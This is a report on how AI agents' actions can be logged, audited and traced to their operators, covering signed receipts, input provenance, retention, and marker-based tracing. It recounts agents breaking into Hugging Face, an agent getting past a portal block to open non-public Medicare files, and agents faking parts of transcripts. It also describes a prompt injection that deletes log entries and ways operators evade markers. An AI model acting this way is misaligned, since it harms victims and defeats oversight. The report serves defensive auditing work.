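An agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence, because a fault or an attack that affects the agent can also affect its account. For example, an agent that followed a thief's instructions might report that it entered a supplier's new bank details "as requested". Figuera makes the same objection to products that collect records inside the agent's process. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence calls for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves. OWASP gives an example of such tampering, in which a prompt injection causes a logging agent to remove fraudulent transactions.

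| Who writes the record | What the writer can observe | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its instructions and the material it reads | Anything it omits or misreports | Anyone who controls the agent, including through a prompt injection |
| The tool | The exact arguments of its calls and the responses | Actions through other tools | Whoever runs the agent software |
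| A gateway | Every call that passes through it | Calls by another route, and often what the agent had read | The gateway's administrators |
| The target system | The requests that reach it and the changes it makes | The letter, Maria's instructions and requests that never arrive | The target system's administrators |

The target system's logs are usually the best evidence of whether the change happened, but they contain little about why. The tool and the agent software can record more of the explanation. A gateway, even one that checks each agent's identity, often belongs to the company whose conduct is in question.

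Figuera proposes a design called Sello, in which the receiving service signs a receipt. The receipt contains an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. The service encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The company that runs the agent can't forge a receipt because it doesn't hold the service's key.

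Figuera acknowledges gaps in the design. The owner receives no receipt for an action that doesn't involve a participating service, and a dishonest service could collude with the agent's operator. Services also have little reason to issue receipts today. If Maria's company owns the supplier database, a receipt from the database would be independent of the agent but not of the company.

It is usually better to compare records from several writers. In Zhao's constructed example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao narrows the claim to emails the agent sent with attachments in March 2026. An auditor then compares the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of approvals and the mail gateway's delivery log.

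For one email, the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and attachment. All three records agree. For a second email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval, so that email alone disproves the firm's claim. For a third, someone lost an hour of the server's log while moving it to new storage, so the auditor can't tell whether the email complied.

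Proving the firm's claim would be much harder than disproving it, because the auditor would need a complete delivery log and a valid approval for every email in it. The auditor also has to match the agent's log and the delivery log in both directions, as with the orchestrator's and database's logs, because an agent entry with no matching delivery may record an action that never happened.

Keita and Homan address a related problem, in which a researcher runs an experiment many times and keeps only the best result. Their system records every run it observes, including failed and interrupted ones, so a reader can see how many took place. It can't count runs made outside the system. A company could number its agents' runs in the same way and give the count to an auditor, which would make a missing run harder to hide.

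### What the agent had read

Even in a complete and unaltered log, the entry for supplier 4471 would look the same whether Maria had asked for a fraudulent account, the agent had misread an honest letter, or a thief had hidden instructions in the letter. To tell these apart, an investigator needs Maria's request and the letter as the agent received it.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' behaviour, describes prompt injection as a problem of tracking how information influences actions. It says records of tool use should distinguish the user's trusted intent from untrusted content. In Maria's case, the log should label her message as an instruction and the letter as outside material. If the software stores both as one block of text, an investigator may be unable to tell which words were hers.

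The company has to save this material during the run. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reporting for agents, warns that manipulated input may be gone after the incident. It therefore recommends recording the full origin of any outside data the agent receives. A web address isn't enough, because a thief can change the page after the agent reads it.

If the log includes the inputs, an investigator can work backwards from the harm. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a tool that starts with a harmful event and finds the last user request before it. The tool then connects the calls in between and looks for an unauthorised operation, a changed target or a broken constraint. For supplier 4471, the operation was allowed but the thief's account had replaced the supplier's. This method could miss the original source if the hidden instructions had entered the agent's memory before Maria's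 request.

The log also needs a reliable link between each input and the action. An agent might explain that it took the account number from "in-3", its label for a letter it received. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) points out that this identifies the source only if the investigator can match the label to a particular saved record. A correct guess about which record the label refers to isn't evidence. The software that receives the letter can avoid the problem by assigning the label itself and storing it with the letter's hash.

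Even then, the hidden instructions in the letter show only that the agent could have followed them, not that they caused the change. They very likely did if the new account number appears only in the hidden text, but if it also appears in Maria's message, the letter may have had nothing to do with the change.

### Privacy, retention and storage

Saving everything the agents read is often inexpensive. If each of the company's 960 daily runs takes in 200 kilobytes of text, or very roughly 50,000 tokens, the total is 192 megabytes a day, or 48 gigabytes over 250 working days, which would fit on an ordinary memory stick. Storage could become a serious cost for a company that runs millions of agents or processes video, but for Maria's company, privacy is the bigger problem.

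*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log may contain the full task, the agent's intermediate reasoning, personal data and details from access tokens. That makes it a valuable target for thieves. The company should restrict who can read the log and never store a usable token or password in it, since an identifier is enough to show which credential the agent used.

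Data protection rules may also require the company to keep no more personal data than it needs, while record-keeping rules in regulated sectors may require it to keep some logs for a minimum time. One way to reconcile them is to store the letters separately and put only their hashes in the log. The company can then delete a letter without breaking the chain. If the supplier later produces its own copy, the company can use the hash to check that it is identical to the one the agent read. But if nobody has a copy, the company can't recover the letter's text from the hash.

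A hash can reveal the data it was made from. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a computer can hash them all and find the match. To prevent this, the software can add a long random value to the number before hashing it, and store that value with the original data. Once the company deletes both, nobody can work out the number from the remaining hash.

Crosby and Wallach's tree also lets a company delete old entries and prove that it deleted only those it was supposed to. The software marks important entries when it writes them, and the marks become part of the hashes higher up the tree. For example, the company could mark every change of bank details and delete routine reads after 90 days. An auditor could then check that no marked entry was missing.

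The company could apply the same distinction to the letters and instructions. It could keep the full inputs for several years for the 24 runs a day in the earlier example that change a supplier's bank details, and delete the other 936 runs' inputs after 90 days. This would greatly reduce the amount of personal data it holds, but an ordinary run can matter later if it changes the agent's memory. In their scan of OpenClaw, Nian and colleagues found an add-on that told the agent to edit a memory file that influences its future behaviour. If hidden instructions entered the supplier agent's memory that way in January and caused a fraudulent change in June, the company would already have deleted the evidence of where they came from. It should therefore also keep the inputs for several years when a run changes the agent's memory.

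## Tracing an agent from the system it affected

Maria's company can investigate the change to supplier 4471 because it runs the agents and can read their logs. An outsider has much less information. If an unknown agent alters a price list on the supplier's own website, the supplier can see the time, the network address the request came from and any login the agent used. The address may identify only a cloud provider with thousands of customers.

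The agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs it, may have given it a separate identity and kept thorough logs. But a name like `agent-supplier-updates` stays inside the operator's systems unless the agent's software sends it with each request. Even then, the supplier needs a way to check the name and find out whose agent it is. Otherwise the supplier doesn't know whom to ask and has to wait for the operator to come forward.

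OpenAI operated the agents involved in two incidents in 2026. Hugging Face noticed an attack but couldn't tell who was behind it, and the Australian government noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The technical report by OpenAI and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give the following sequence:

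| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into its production systems | Does not know of the attack |
| 16 July | Announces that AI agents attacked it, without knowing whose, and that it has told law enforcement | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | | Investigates an alert about its own research systems and sees no link to Hugging Face |
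| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI asks about | Finds Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored elsewhere, and asks Hugging Face to replace them |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events, and it later recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside system they had used. Its forensic timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), matches those logs with the company's own and covers about 17,600 actions. On 16 July, however, Hugging Face still didn't know which model the agents used or whether a vendor hosted it. It might have been an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so the company had no obvious vendor to contact.

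Three matches connected the two investigations on 20 July. OpenAI had found credentials in a storage account at another company, and Hugging Face knew that its attacker had taken the same ones. Hugging Face had also found that storage account in its own investigation, and the hostname of an internal OpenAI server.

Together these clues made a strong case, but any one of them could have misled investigators. Two different thieves can copy the same credential, and OpenAI's hostname could have meant that the attacker had broken into OpenAI too. OpenAI held the stored files and Hugging Face held the record of the theft, so neither could have made the match alone. Willison (2026), working from a talk by OpenAI, writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company realised the two incidents were the same when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

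Outsiders also investigated the attack. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI Huggingface attack*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces scripts the agents left in public to data stores under two Hugging Face account names. This helped map the attack, but an account name alone does not show which company ran the agents.

Only OpenAI had the records to identify individual agents. It gave investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents had chosen their own names, and METR at first thought that "PHASEONE", which was part of two agents' names, referred to a phase of a project.

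METR also found that agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tool-record tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different logs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm it, so its review doesn't settle the question.

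### Whether shared credentials mattered

OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login to an internal software store. Agents used the login to leave messages for one another in May, and it was involved in an earlier compromise of the store. OpenAI removed it from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. No published account attributes the delay in identifying OpenAI to this login. The agents used it only inside OpenAI, so Hugging Face could not have used it to tell them apart.

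A different kind of sharing may have made Hugging Face's own logs ambiguous. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could use them. A log entry under one of those users' names could therefore record the actions of any of several agents, or of the user, who had nothing to do with the attack.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began earlier but became known later. The agent was researching public medical spending on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way to open non-public files, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports.

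- **18 June:** The agent opens the files, and the government's systems don't detect it.
- **August:** OpenAI becomes aware of the access, according to the Australian government's account in BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. OpenAI had begun reviewing its models' past activity after the Hugging Face incident.
- **10 September:** OpenAI notifies Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, through a general email inbox.
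- **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident.

OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the access. It had known for between 10 and 40 of those days, depending on when in August it found out. Better tracing could have shortened only the time before OpenAI found out, because the rest of the delay depended on how quickly it chose to tell the government.

The evidence that identified the agent came from OpenAI's own review. No public account describes any such evidence from the Australian side. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will examine why government systems missed the breach.

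The government therefore has to rely on OpenAI's account unless it can check that account against its own records. Albanese says the agent also wrote files to an internal server, but Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published account does not confirm this. Albanese and OpenAI both say they have no evidence that the agent opened patient records. The Australian Signals Directorate is helping with a forensic investigation, which could establish whether the agent wrote the files if the server kept adequate logs.

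Nothing in these reports suggests that a shared credential was involved. Novaknown describes a portal where anyone could request reports anonymously, so an ordinary visitor would not have needed a login.

### Giving the agent a marker to read

*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to find an operator who has not come forward. Many agents send what they read to a language model hosted by another company, the vendor. The vendor's logs link each model call to an account, but the vendor can't see what the agent does elsewhere. The victim can see those actions but not the account. The proposed method links the actions to the account by giving the agent something distinctive to read.

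Suppose an unknown agent keeps emailing the supplier to ask for money. The process would work like this:

1. The supplier reports the emails to an authority, such as the police or an email provider's abuse team.
2. The authority replies to the agent and includes an invented reference code, say `RQ-7K2M94`. If the agent doesn't accept messages, the authority has to put the code somewhere the agent is likely to go next, with a trigger that records when the agent reads it.
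3. The authority sends the code and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
4. Each vendor searches the model calls from that window. If the agent passed the reply to its model unchanged, the code appears in one vendor's log, linked to a session and an account.
5. The vendor can warn the account holder, suspend the account, or give the result to the authority for an investigation.

Instead of inventing a code, the authority can sometimes use text the agent has already read, as long as the text is long enough and appears in no other session in the window. The agent in the Medicare case saw internal file names, for example, and an unusual one might have worked as a marker. But someone in the government would first have had to notice the visit, and the vendor would have had to keep the log.

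An exact code works well if the operator isn't trying to hide. In the tests, the search recovered every code inserted into a conversation. Ordinary processing can still remove a code before it reaches the model, for instance when the agent's software summarises a web page. A dishonest operator can rewrite all incoming text to destroy any codes.

To trace dishonest operators, the proposal uses properties of the text that survive rewriting, such as the mood of a caller or the purpose and layout of a web page. Many innocent sessions share any one property, so the authority secretly draws several from a long list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them. In the conversation test, the authority drew five properties from a list of 30, one of 142,506 possible combinations. The vendor reported a match if a session contained at least three of the five. An operator who knew the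 list but not the draw would have to remove 28 of the 30 properties to be certain of avoiding a match.

### How well the markers worked

The tests covered three kinds of agent. The first held conversations, which the researchers generated with a language model. The second collected web pages, which came from a public archive. The third tried to solve 15 hacking challenges on purpose-built websites. The authority put five properties in each row of the table.

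| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Found with no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after rewriting aimed at the known list | Unmarked sessions or pages matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

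Even with high detection rates, the person reviewing the matches would see many false ones. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active at a vendor during the window, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 150 false matches. At the error rate for web pages, 10,000 unrelated sessions would produce about 1,060. The vendor would rank the matches, but suspending every account on the list would mostly hurt innocent customers.

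Under stricter settings, where the authority placed nine properties in a conversation and the vendor required six, false matches fell to 0.20%, or about 20 in 10,000, but the search found only 79% of marked conversations. The authority could then mark the agent a second time and keep only the sessions that matched twice. If the errors were independent, this would remove almost all false matches, but the search would have only about a 62% chance of finding the right session both times. The errors might well be correlated, though, because an innocent conversation that resembles the marked one could match twice.

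The table also shows that an operator who knows the list can hide most marked conversations. Adding properties makes that harder, and with nine in each conversation, the same kind of rewriting left 84.7% detectable. The rewriting also more than doubled the length of the messages and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers, which a scammer may need. An operator could instead discard every conversation that contained enough properties from the list, but at the stricter setting this also discarded 84% of unmarked conversations.

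These results come from laboratory tests, none of which searched a commercial vendor's live logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The error rate for hacking challenges comes from only 150 sessions.

### Who may search, and what a search can miss

*Who Owns This Agent?* restricts requests to authorities that have an authenticated relationship with the vendor, so victims can't make requests themselves. The vendor should check that each request has a legitimate basis, limit how many it accepts and keep a record for auditors. The vendor runs the search internally, so the authority doesn't see unrelated customers' conversations. It also has to keep the request secret from the operator.

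These rules would have been hard to apply in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was both vendor and operator, so a request could hardly have been kept secret from the operator. One of the models was for internal research only, so a search limited to customers' accounts might have missed it. Hugging Face would also have had to send its request to every participating vendor, because it didn't know which model the agents were using.

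The protocol's most serious limit is that it cannot trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computers, because no vendor sees the text. *Who Owns This Agent?* excludes such agents and argues that even malicious operators often choose hosted models because these are more capable and easier to use. That is true of several recent attacks, but the advantage may be small. Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines to analyse the attack. A patient criminal could accept a slightly older model to avoid leaving a vendor log.

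Even a successful search identifies only a session and an account. If Maria's company used one vendor account for all twelve agents, the vendor could identify the company but not the agent. Shared accounts are a smaller problem here because the victim can at least contact the company.

### Identifiers that agents show openly

A simpler idea, which Alan Chan and co-authors proposed in 2024, is to give AI systems IDs, so that people dealing with a system could look up information about it and investigators would know whom to contact after an incident. Chan also contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which makes traceable identity one of its ten principles for managing agents. The Consensus lists "infrastructure to identify and authenticate agents" among its research priorities, so its contributors evidently consider that work unfinished.

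With an open identifier, the affected system would log the agent's ID when the agent visited. Nobody would have to place a marker, and the method would also work for self-hosted models. The ID would need a signature that the system could check, because otherwise any program could falsely identify itself as an OpenAI agent.

An ID would probably not have alerted the Australian government to the breach, since its systems weren't checking for one. But after OpenAI's email, investigators could have searched the portal's log for the ID and checked OpenAI's account of what the agent did. They could also have searched the logs of other government websites for visits OpenAI had missed.

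Tracing an agent by its ID would have been less reliable at Hugging Face, because those agents worked through other organisations' systems and used other people's credentials. An ID that OpenAI's software normally attached might never have arrived. An operator can reduce this risk by adding the ID at a gateway, but only for traffic that passes through that gateway.

### Privacy, surveillance and operators who refuse

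An identifier that stays the same on every website would let site operators track the person behind the agent. Suppose Maria has a personal agent that uses three different websites to order her medicine, read about employment law and look for a new job. If the operators compared their logs, they could build a profile of her without knowing her name, and a single delivery address would be enough to reveal it.

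An issuer could give the agent a different identifier for each site and keep the list that connects them. If a site reported a harmful visit, the issuer would reveal the principal only after a legal process. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a similar Chinese design. Separate identifiers protect Maria from the websites, but a government could demand the issuer's list or a thief could steal it. Her protection therefore depends on the courts and on how long the issuer keeps the list.

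*Who Owns This Agent?* presents its markers as a way to avoid this problem, because ordinary operators don't have to register or reveal their identity while their agents run. That is an advantage, but the vendor has to keep searchable logs of what its customers' agents read. An authority could also misuse the search, for example by putting a marker on a page about a protest and then asking vendors whose agents had read it. The requirement for a legitimate basis is meant to prevent this, but it works only if vendors can refuse requests and auditors can see them. A false match would also expose someone whose agent never visited the page.

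Criminals have little reason to show a genuine ID. Websites could refuse agents without one, or let them read pages but not change anything. But an agent can operate a browser and pass as a person. To keep such agents out, a website would have to ask every visitor to prove they were human, which would extend the loss of privacy to people who don't use agents.

Open identifiers are more useful for tracing accidents, where the operator has no reason to hide. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A website could reasonably start by requiring IDs only from agents that change records or make payments, and let anyone read public pages without one.
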